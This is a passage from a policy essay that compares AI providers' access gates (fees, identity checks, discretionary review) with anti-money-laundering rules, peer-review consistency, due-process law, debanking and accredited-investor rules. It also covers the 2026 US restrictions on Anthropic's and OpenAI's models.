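Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that banks are insensitive to both risk and reward because large organisations fall into routines, with staff following a standard procedure for opening accounts whatever the manual says about weighing each customer. FATF's president similarly complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach". Case-by-case approval of access to AI capabilities may also turn into a checklist once there are enough applicants. An AI company can probably avoid this if it reviews 50 power-grid testers a year, but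 may not if it promises thousands of security researchers an answer in two days.

### How much criminal money the system catches

The best-known estimate of the system's overall effect comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which divides the money authorities recover by the money criminals make. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures as about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times what authorities recover.

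Other estimates are higher but still small. The United Nations put the share at 0.2% in 2011, and Europol at 1.1% in 2016. All of these estimates rest on a guess about total criminal income, which nobody can observe, and Pol admits that the data are poorly validated. The cost figure is also rough, though it is similar to the $274 billion that a survey cited by Judge and Kashyap gives for all financial crime compliance worldwide in 2022. Neither cost figure includes the harm to honest customers whose accounts banks close.

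A more serious objection is that seizures don't measure deterrence. Suppose criminals make $3 trillion a year under the present rules and the authorities seize $3 billion, or 0.1%. The seizure rate is the same whether criminals would have made $3.3 trillion without the rules or still $3 trillion. In the first case the rules prevent $300 billion of criminal income a year, about as much as they cost, and in the second they prevent none. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred everyone would leave nothing to seize. Pol's own earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, treats the seizure rate only as an interim proxy.

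The price launderers charge would be a more useful measure, for the same reason that the price of a fake account is a good measure of a platform's checks. If the rules worked, laundering should have become more expensive. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) found no evidence that it has, or that there is less of it. Reliable data on laundering are scarce, so this doesn't prove the rules have failed, but it is discouraging after three decades and such high costs. *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?* (Sproat, 2023) likewise concluded that Britain's rules cost billions of pounds and had no significant effect on the level of drug trafficking.

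Comparing countries doesn't settle whether the rules reduce crime either. Countries that follow the rules closely tend to have less crime, but they also tend to be rich, as Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) note, and their wealth may explain both.

The system does help investigators. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018. Of those who answered, 72% had used banks' reports in existing investigations. In 2023 the IRS said that in more than 83% of the criminal cases it had recommended for prosecution over three years, the main suspect had a related report on file. A report can be on file without having led anyone to the suspect, so the IRS figure doesn't show how often the reports helped.

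Investigators also have to find the useful reports among the rest. In 2022 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, analysed 7,000 reports and found 454, about 6%, that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials or people under sanctions. The others were not necessarily false alarms, since they may have been useful for something else. Report counts also exclude alerts that bank staff investigated and dismissed.

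Since then, the US government has made company owners harder to identify. It had been building a national database of them, but in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that wider exemptions had left gaps in the reporting, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

Shell companies pose almost the same problem for AI providers. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their most dangerous tiers for organisations, and an organisation can have a registration number and a representative with a valid passport while somebody else controls it. A provider that checks only the person who fills in the form would repeat the mistake the banks made in a third of their requests for documents. It also has to ask who owns the company and check the answer against something other than the company's own declaration.

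Monitoring should work better in AI than in banking because an AI provider can read both the question and the answer, though it may have agreed not to keep them, or a reseller may be hiding the real user. A bank can see that $9,000 moved from one account to another but usually can't see what it paid for. Large legitimate customers may still be hard to monitor. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* notes that rich clients can hide questionable transfers in a much larger volume of ordinary business. A scientist at a busy virology institute could similarly hide a few dangerous questions among many routine ones.

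Banks are legally required to check customers' identities and face enormous fines if they fail, whereas most AI access programmes are voluntary. Even so, regulators have fined nearly every large American and Western European bank over money laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced penalties of more than $3 billion (The Regulatory Review, *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*, 2026). If banks fail this often under threat of fines, voluntary checks by AI companies look unreliable.

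But launderers are often profitable customers for a bank, which gives it a reason not to investigate them closely. Someone who asks an AI model a few hundred questions about a pathogen brings in almost no revenue, and an attack traced to the model could ruin the provider. AI providers therefore have a stronger commercial reason than banks do to catch their most dangerous users. Their incentives are closer to a bank's when the suspicious customer is a reseller that buys in bulk.

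The value of a check also depends on how many wrongdoers there are and what they want. Launderers are numerous and want profit, so a rule that made laundering 10% more expensive would do some good even if nearly all the money still got through. Fraudsters and extortionists who use AI are similar, so the evidence from finance applies to them fairly well. People who want to start an epidemic are few and may not care about cost. An access control that deters most of them but lets one through may have failed completely, and because attempts are so rare, a provider might not learn for years whether its control works.

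Criminals can choose from thousands of banks and firms that sell companies. If each provider decided independently and accepted attackers at the 5.4% rate for the apparent terrorist, an attacker would have a 15% chance of success with three providers to try and an 81% chance with 30. Only a few companies offer the strongest closed models, so mediocre checks could protect those models better than similar checks protect the financial system. That advantage disappears if approved customers resell access, because each reseller gives attackers another provider to try.

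Stricter checks can also push people elsewhere. When American banks came under closer scrutiny, launderers had more reason to use money-transfer firms, and in 1994 Congress required those firms to register with the government. Judge and Kashyap report that supervision of these firms is still much weaker than supervision of banks. Governments could at least regulate the firms, whereas someone who gives up on a closed AI model and downloads an open-weight one has no provider to check them.

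## Arbitrary decisions: consistency, reasons and appeals

A decision can be right and still be arbitrary. If a reviewer tosses a coin and happens to turn away a criminal, the next honest applicant faces the same coin. Error rates measure how often a gate gets people wrong. Arbitrariness is about how the provider reaches its decisions, and four questions make it testable:

- **Consistency:** do two applicants with the same evidence get the same answer?
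- **Notice:** can applicants find out beforehand what they need?
- **Reasons:** does a refused applicant learn why?
- **Appeal:** can someone other than the original decision-maker overturn the result?

The table scores each gate as it would work if the provider ran it well.

| | Fee gate | Identity gate | Judgement gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Good for a flat fee, mixed if a classifier sets the charge | Good where a public record settles the matter | Poor unless the provider measures and corrects it |
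| Notice | Good until the price changes | Good | Mixed, because reviewers may weigh unlisted factors |
| Reasons | Good for a refusal, poor for the price | Good, since something specific is missing | Mixed, because some reasons would help attackers |
| Appeal | Poor, since nobody hears complaints about the price | Good, since a document can prove the mistake | Mixed, since a second reviewer may just have another opinion |

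### Who sets the price

Few access controls are as consistent as a flat fee, but the provider has to choose the amount. A provider that wants to keep hobbyists out can raise its fee from $500 to $5,000 without refusing anyone. The hobbyists then have no decision to appeal, and the provider doesn't have to explain the new price.

Charging more for risky requests adds another problem, because a classifier decides which requests are risky. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic's security classifiers have the same kind of safety margin as its biology classifiers, so they flag some requests that are probably harmless. With a surcharge, users would pay extra for these requests instead of getting a weaker model's answer.

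The bill could also change even if the user did nothing differently. In June 2026 Anthropic retrained a classifier to block a newly reported trick, and the new version flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Suppose a programmer's wrongly flagged requests rose from 100 to 500 a month after such an update. If the provider charged $0.02 per flagged request and doubled the price after every 50, as in the earlier example, the programmer's monthly surcharge would rise from $3 to $1,023.

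A provider could limit the damage by listing each surcharge on the bill and refunding any charged by mistake. But it would still need reviewers to read the disputed requests and decide whether they were harmless, as it would to settle disputes over deposits.

### Two committees, one set of papers

The best evidence on how consistently experts judge applications comes from academic peer review. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Reviewers in the second experiment didn't know that another committee had the same paper.

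| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accept a share $a$ of papers at random, they disagree on $2a(1-a)$ of them, which gives the chance figures. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly too low, because it treats 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

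Some of these papers were borderline, and reviewers could reasonably have accepted or rejected them. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that disagreement in 2021 fell to 16.0% if they allowed for papers that a committee had marked as borderline. But in 24 cases, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

Most access programmes probably approve a larger share of applicants than NeurIPS accepts, and then the inconsistency falls mainly on the people they refuse. If two reviewers each approve a share $a$ and disagree on a share $d$, the share of one reviewer's refusals that the other would approve is

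$$\frac{d}{2(1-a)}.$$

Two reviewers can agree on most applicants and still disagree on many of the refusals. If each approves 90 of the same 100 applicants and they disagree on only ten, each would approve five of the ten people the other refuses.

The NeurIPS results became more arbitrary when the committees had to be more selective. The committees picked 29 and 25 of the 882 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. An access tier reserved for a few outstanding applicants could have the same problem, though admitting everyone who met a standard, instead of picking the best, could avoid some of it.

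The conference also asked reviewers to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which is closer to judging danger than to judging quality. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag, so clearer instructions might help. Reviewers of AI access also have more facts to rely on, such as registrations and contracts, so they should agree more often than judges of scientific novelty.

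Decision-makers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but both would be wrong. Similarly, a provider that refused every unfamiliar institution would be consistent, even if some of those refusals were mistakes. If mistakes are inevitable, some variation may even be useful, because it stops the same kind of applicant from losing every time.

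An AI company could easily repeat the NeurIPS experiment by sending a random tenth of its applications to two reviewers. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless one found a fatal flaw. For access to a dangerous capability, it would be safer to have a third reviewer settle disagreements.

### What refused applicants can do

Under its rules for Daybreak, OpenAI gives clear reasons for some decisions and none for others. When it withdraws an individual's access because of a changed plan or security setting, it tells the user in a notice to check which requirement they no longer meet, and the user can fix the problem. When verification fails, support staff "cannot override the decision" or explain the checks. The system may offer another attempt, but someone whose passport it misread can't find out that this was the cause.

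When OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts because of its own technical fault, it mostly hurt honest users. If the fault had let in people who never passed the check, OpenAI had good reason to act quickly. But everyone affected had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting back in.

Anthropic's published lists of evidence give applicants better notice, though matching one doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic also reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Those policies are public, but Anthropic alone decides whether someone has broken them.

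Anthropic's seven-day wait before reapplying is generous compared with a permanent refusal, and applicants can download a copy of what they submitted.

Reapplying is still a poor substitute for an appeal, because the new reviewer judges whether the person qualifies now, not whether the first decision was right. If a reviewer doesn't recognise a genuine foreign certificate, the applicant can reapply and hope for a better-informed reviewer. Anthropic would learn of the mistake from a successful appeal and could then correct it for everyone with that certificate.

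Both companies have a reason to limit what they tell rejected applicants. If a provider tells a forger that the hologram on a driving licence looked wrong, the forger will improve it next time. But telling an applicant "we could not confirm that you work for this company" reveals little about the checks and lets an honest applicant respond. The provider could keep the details of its checks secret and still let a reviewer from outside the original team see the whole file.

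### June and July 2026

The four questions apply to governments too, and in the summer of 2026 the US government did badly on all of them. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to show those models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom they would choose with the government. Trump stated that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. The order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

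A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. If it had already verified its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans.

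The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nearly all foreigners. It was also unclear whether answering a question over the internet counts as exporting the model, since users never receive its parameters.

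Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In his account the order was a last resort. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated with Fable.

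If Anthropic was right about that, Commerce treated similar cases differently, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The lack of published reasons also encouraged speculation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the order as part of the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

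The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, the earlier version that Anthropic had given to its Glasswing partners. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. In Constantin's view, the export rule determined who kept access, and merit played no part.

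On 23 June a legal technology company sued the government over the order. Three days later, Commerce let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained its new classifier, and both models returned on 1 July. The reversal came from private talks between Anthropic and the government, so it offers little guidance to the next company in the same position.

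Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, but its criteria were unclear. The government allowed a general release on 8 July.

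### How much has to be secret

Think tanks that usually disagree made similar complaints. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an approval process for AI like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. But it considers the government's informal system worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under a law passed by Congress. Under the informal system, companies had no public standard to meet and no formal way to contest a decision.

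*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, warns that secrecy makes favouritism easy. Officials could, for example, name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The article acknowledges that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for developers but declined to publish it.

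There is a serious case for some secrecy. If the government published its hacking test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its dangerous abilities. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers until the company fixed it. TechSpot reports that officials wanted the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile users got the model. Even a classified test can be useful. A commentary in Just Security praises the June order for creating a government benchmark of dangerous hacking ability, which a binding review of new models would need.

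These arguments justify hiding test questions and unpatched flaws from the public, but they don't justify withholding the evidence from Anthropic, which had to know about the flaw to fix it, or keeping secret who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

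### Closed bank accounts

Banks have struggled with the same conflict between secrecy and fairness for decades. American law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity. If the bank then closes the account, its staff may refuse to explain why. This protects investigations, but if the bank has confused a customer with someone of the same name, the customer may never find out.

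Such closures, often called debanking, became a political issue because some customers believed that banks had dropped them for their views or for lawful but unpopular businesses. In August 2025, Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that gave bank regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. Regulators had used this idea to question banks about customers who might attract bad publicity. The order also required lenders backed by the Small Business Administration to look for customers they had wrongly dropped and offer to take them back. In October 2025, two of the main regulators proposed a rule that would stop them from penalising banks over reputation risk.

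These measures mainly limit the grounds for closing an account and don't give every customer a right to an explanation. Britain has gone further. Its rules require banks to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing most accounts opened from 28 April 2026, with exceptions that include suspected crime. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for withdrawing access, and give a full explanation unless that would expose an investigation or a security check.

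### Permits that must issue and permits that may

In American "shall issue" states, officials must license anyone who meets the listed conditions to carry a handgun, whereas in "may issue" states they could refuse someone who met them all. New York, for instance, required "proper cause", which its courts took to mean a greater need for self-defence than other people had. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). It did not object to shall-issue systems in general, including those with background checks, but left open challenges to exorbitant fees and long waits.

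An identity gate works like a shall-issue permit, and a judgement gate like a may-issue one. The ruling doesn't apply to AI, because it rests on the constitutional right to bear arms. But the distinction also matters for due process, the rule that the government must follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine what due process would require if the government licensed AI developers. A developer would first have to show a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to the licence, and hoping to get one wouldn't be enough. By the same reasoning, a user who met every condition for a must-issue permit would have a strong claim, while an applicant for a may-issue permit would probably have none. Discretion therefore leaves the applicant with less legal protection, in addition to making the decision harder to predict.

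Where there is an entitlement, courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to lead to a mistake that a better one would avoid, and what the better procedure would cost the government. A security firm that lost access halfway through a contract could lose its business. If the cause might be a mix-up over company names, an hour with an official could prevent the mistake at little cost. That firm would have a good case for a hearing before it lost access.

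Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971) as a precedent. Georgia had suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents unless they deposited money to cover possible claims, and it did not consider whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing on that question before suspending a licence. In emergencies, however, officials can act before a hearing, as when they seize diseased food.

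These duties bind the government, not private companies. OpenAI can refuse an applicant without a hearing unless a contract or a law requires one. The legal position is less clear for Anthropic's Specialized Access because the US government takes part in the review, and a court might have to decide how far a refusal was the government's decision.

For the government's orders to Anthropic, the emergency exception matters most. If officials sincerely believed that Fable 5 could help attackers cause serious harm, they had a reason to act on a Friday evening without a hearing. Under a licensing law with proper safeguards, they would then have had to show Anthropic their evidence and promptly defend the orders before someone impartial.

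## Fairness: who is shut out by each gate

A provider can follow a fair procedure and still repeatedly turn away the same kinds of people. Fees keep out people with little money. Identity checks keep out people who have no accepted document or live in a country the provider doesn't serve. Case-by-case review is hardest on people without an institutional affiliation, reputation or contacts. Two gates with the same false refusal rate can therefore differ in fairness, because the people refused by one may have fewer alternatives. A drug company that loses access to a model can hire consultants, but a public laboratory with no spare money probably can't.

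### When a price finds the people in need

Defenders of prices usually argue that people show how much they need something by paying for it, and critics usually reply that they also show how much money they have. The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, worked out when each argument is stronger.

Weitzman compares a market price with the simplest kind of rationing, in which everyone gets the same amount. At price $p$, a person wants

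$$x = A - B\lambda p + \varepsilon.$$

$\varepsilon$ is how far the person's need is above or below average, and $\lambda$ is how much an extra dollar matters to them. Poor people have a high $\lambda$, so the same price deters them more. $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the units are chosen so that $\varepsilon$ averages 0 and $\lambda$ averages 1.

In the ideal outcome, people get the average amount plus or minus their own $\varepsilon$, whatever their income. An equal ration takes no account of need, so its average squared error is the variance of need, $V[\varepsilon]$. A price does respond to need, but it also responds to money, which produces an error of $B^2p^2V[\lambda]$. The price does better when

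$$V[\varepsilon] > B^2p^2V[\lambda],$$

that is, when differences in need affect what people buy more than differences in income do. Rationing does better when incomes matter more. A higher price also favours rationing, because it makes any gap in income count for more.

Suppose a well-funded drug company and an unfunded outbreak laboratory share 100 hours a week on a restricted biology model. The laboratory needs 60 hours to trace a new virus, and the company needs 40. Let $A$ be 80, $B$ be 0.3 and the price $100 an hour. If a dollar matters three times as much to the laboratory ($\lambda$ of 1.5 against 0.5), the company buys $80 - 15 - 10 = 55$ hours and the laboratory buys $80 - 45 + 10 = 45$. If their budgets are similar ($\lambda$ of 1.1 against 0.9), they buy close to the 40 and 60 hours they need.

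| | Ideal | Equal ration | Price, unequal budgets | Price, similar budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company, hours | 40 | 50 | 55 | 43 |
| Outbreak laboratory, hours | 60 | 50 | 45 | 57 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 100 | 225 | 9 |

On these figures, a price and an equal ration tie when a dollar matters exactly twice as much to the public laboratory as to the drug company. The real gap is probably wider, so an equal ration would serve them better. A price would work well for two security firms of similar size.

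An entry fee can completely exclude a user who could afford some access at an hourly price. Suppose a laboratory needs 60 hours and has $2,000, enough for 45 hours at the hourly price. If the provider instead charges $5,000 to get in, the laboratory loses all 60 hours rather than 15. A refundable deposit also shuts out anyone who can't raise the money.

Weitzman assumed that nobody could tell who needed the good most, but a reviewer tries to find that out. He also left out what happens to the money, and warned that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". In the example, the provider collects $10,000 a week and could spend some of it on free hours for the laboratory, as long as it knew which customer was the laboratory.

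Equal rations require an identity check, because anyone who can open ten accounts gets ten rations. A provider that checks identity could sell each verified user a small allowance at a low price and charge the market price for the rest. India's ration shops do something similar with food, selling households limited amounts of some goods at a fixed, subsidised price. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?* models these shops. In the model, a government that cared about welfare might use them because they redistribute income and protect poor households when prices jump, though a government that cared only about efficiency never would.

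Defenders of prices also reply that the alternatives favour the rich too, and take longer. According to a post on Econlib, an economics website, wealthier people would have got many of the first Covid vaccine doses if governments had sold them, but they got many of them without a price too, and American states slowed the rollout by arguing over what was fair. Delay could matter just as much to the outbreak laboratory. If cases double every week and a free programme takes three weeks to approve the laboratory, the outbreak grows eightfold in the meantime. The laboratory might prefer to pay $5,000 and start today, if a donor could lend it the money.

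### Hurdles that cost time instead of money

A provider can also make applicants spend time. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that a tedious procedure can help a benefit reach the right people. The procedure wastes effort, but the better targeting can be worth the waste if it puts off mainly those who need the benefit least. A three-hour queue costs $45 in lost wages for somebody who earns $15 an hour and $600 for somebody who earns $200 an hour. Well-paid people who have little use for the benefit will not queue.

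By this reasoning, a long application form is fairer to poor applicants than a fee. Suppose the form takes 20 hours to complete. That costs the drug company $3,000 if its scientist's time is worth $150 an hour, and costs the laboratory $600 at $30 an hour. A flat fee of $1,000 would cost both the same.

An application requirement can put the heavier burden on the wrong applicant. Large organisations have grants officers fill in the forms instead of scientists, and an experienced one might finish in five hours at $60 an hour, for $300. At a small laboratory, the only virologist may have to write the application at night during an outbreak, when an hour of that person's time is worth far more than $30.

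OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* shows how long such forms can be. The program offers free API access to GPT-Rosalind for defensive work such as tracking outbreaks. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and small companies can apply, so it could suit the outbreak laboratory well. The form has 14 boxes for answers of up to 2,500 characters each, which comes to about 6,000 words if all are filled. OpenAI also asks for a rough budget showing what the team could do with different amounts of funding.

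OpenAI needs some of those answers, such as how the team will keep the model secure. But it gets too many applications to give unsuccessful teams detailed feedback. A team can revise its proposal and try again, but it has to guess what was wrong with the last one, which an experienced grant writer will do better.

The time an application takes is also becoming a weaker filter because AI can do the writing. One scientist in Anthropic's biology cases had Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour. At that speed, a reseller who wanted 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 hours, instead of 100,000 at 20 hours per application. Even 20 hours of paperwork was never likely to deter an attacker who wants only one account.

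### People without papers, and countries without service

An estimated 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The estimate was 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017.

Many of the 800 million people without ID are children whose births were never registered, so the figure overstates the problem for AI access. Biometric Update also reports that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have ID. The exceptions are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer than 70% of adults have it in eight countries, including Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda. Few people who can do professional virology or security work are likely to lack any ID. But the most common obstacles to getting ID are its cost and the journey to collect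 it, so requiring it also imposes a cost on people who don't have it.

Gaps in ID coverage would matter more if providers switched from passport scans to online digital IDs. The switch could spare users from uploading scans that thieves might steal, but 2.9 billion people have no digital ID they can use for remote transactions, according to *Global Progress in Identification*, a summary from ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific. Women, rural communities and less educated people are the worst affected. A provider could reduce this unfairness by accepting either passport scans or digital IDs.

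A valid passport doesn't help someone whose country the provider doesn't serve. Some of the scientists Anthropic caught using Claude from unsupported countries may have been legitimate researchers, in which case denying them access was a false refusal. A regional ban may still be justified, for example because the provider can't investigate a laboratory there, but it also shuts out honest scientists, who can do nothing to qualify.

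Even where OpenAI offers a restricted model, the terms can depend on the country. Only laboratories at American universities can get the free academic plan for GPT-Rosalind. A laboratory in Kampala or Dhaka would need a paid agreement or a successful application to the biodefence programme. The free plan doesn't automatically include the security and privacy arrangements that OpenAI gives enterprise customers.

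### Researchers without an institution

People who work alone have a much better chance of getting access for security work than for biology. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but none of OpenAI's biology programmes is open to individuals.

There are good reasons for the difference. Misuse in biology could do more harm, and an institution can watch its own staff. But some of OpenAI's conditions are hard on small institutions. The insider controls in its general biology programme include separating duties, which is difficult with a staff of three. OpenAI also requires institutions to cover it against third-party claims, and exempts only government bodies that can't legally agree to this. A large university can leave that risk to its lawyers and insurers. Whether a small charity can accept it depends on how much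 money the charity has, although OpenAI doesn't ask about that.

Institutional access also gives researchers who depend on it one more reason to stay in a bad job. OpenAI won't transfer credits from its Researcher Access Program when a researcher changes university, so the researcher has to apply again.

Contacts also matter when reviewers have more freedom, as when Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about a bias towards established institutions. Providers could make this bias easier to measure by publishing approval rates by country and type of institution, which would give attackers very little help.

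### Money or knowledge: the accredited-investor rule

The United States has debated for more than 40 years whether wealth or knowledge should qualify people to make risky investments. Private companies can sell investments without the disclosures required of public companies. Under a 1982 rule, they sell most of these investments to "accredited investors". An individual qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 for a couple). ACC Docket's *Redefining the Accredited Investor* explains the rationale that such people should be able to understand the risks and survive the losses.

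Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have never raised the limits for inflation. The share of households that qualified rose from about 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5%, or 24.3 million households, in 2022, according to an SEC staff report that Cooley PubCo (2023) describes. The rule therefore became much looser without anyone deciding that it should. If an AI provider set a fee in dollars and never adjusted it, the fee would also exclude fewer people over time, and the change would probably happen much faster.

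*Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 6,392 people by SEC economists, is the best evidence on whether wealth is a good substitute for knowledge. It found that 12.6% of individuals qualified as accredited investors. The share of households that qualify is higher, partly because a household can count several people's earnings as one income. On an 11-question test about mutual funds, accredited investors got 5.9 right on average, compared with 3.7 for other investors.

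Wealth is therefore some evidence of knowledge, but the groups overlap a lot. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread Carman and colleagues report, about a fifth of the other investors know more than the average accredited investor. Because the other investors are nearly five times as numerous, people above that level who fail the wealth test outnumber those who pass it by roughly two to one. Mutual funds are also much simpler than private companies, so 5.9 out of 11 is not a reassuring score for people the law treats as sophisticated.

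Accredited investors were also more likely to say that someone had persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return (16.6% against 10.1%). Carman and colleagues treat a yes answer as a sign of possible fraud, though some people may have been thinking of an ordinary savings product. Fraudsters have more reason to approach the rich, so the figures don't show that rich people are more gullible.

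In 2020 the SEC opened the rule to holders of three professional licences, whatever their wealth, saying that wealth should not be "the sole means of establishing financial sophistication", as ThinkAdvisor reported. The change let in few people. Only 1.7% of those surveyed said they had one of the licences, and about two-fifths of these licence holders already qualified through wealth or income. Part of the reason is that, for two of the three licences, candidates must be associated with a member firm of the industry's regulatory body or a similar organisation to sit the exam, according to the SEC's order in the Federal Register (2020). A self-taught investor who knew the whole syllabus would still need an employer to get either licence, much as an independent biologist would to get access to GPT-Rosalind.

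An exam open to everyone would remove that obstacle. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would create one, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*. On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comments on recognising such an exam and on accepting more credentials, such as an accountant's licence. According to Hunter (2026) in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, the exam would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, last two hours and cost roughly $100. Anyone over 18 could take it, and a pass would be valid for ten years.

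Representative Flood, who sponsored the exam proposal in the House, argued that the definition "should not be tied exclusively to wealth", as Thomson Reuters reported. *Want to be an Accredited Investor?* (2024) summarises the critics' reply that only money protects people when a risky investment fails. They have a point, because a high exam score doesn't help someone cover living costs after losing their investment. State securities regulators instead recommended a narrower definition in 2023, according to freewritings.law (2023). Leaving retirement savings out of net worth, for instance, would cut the share of individuals who qualify from 12.6% to 9.4%.

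The case for a wealth test is weaker for AI than for investing. Wealthy investors can absorb their own losses, but the victims of a computer attack or an epidemic are strangers to the user who caused it. The user's wealth helps those victims only if a court can make the user pay, and no user could pay for an epidemic.

The case for an exam also changes, because knowledge makes an investor safer but makes a malicious virologist more dangerous. An exam could still keep out the group Redwood Research worries about most, amateurs who need a model's help because they lack expertise, and it would be fairer to self-taught people than requiring a degree or employer. Somebody would have to supervise it, though, since a candidate at home could ask an AI model for the answers. They would also have to check that the person taking the exam was the one who would use the account.

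### Free seats, credits and sponsors

AI companies already try to keep price from shutting out scientists. In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists a year of Claude. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. OpenAI announced a scheme for 100,000 researchers in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The stated aim is to keep AI's benefits from being concentrated in "a few companies and well-resourced labs".

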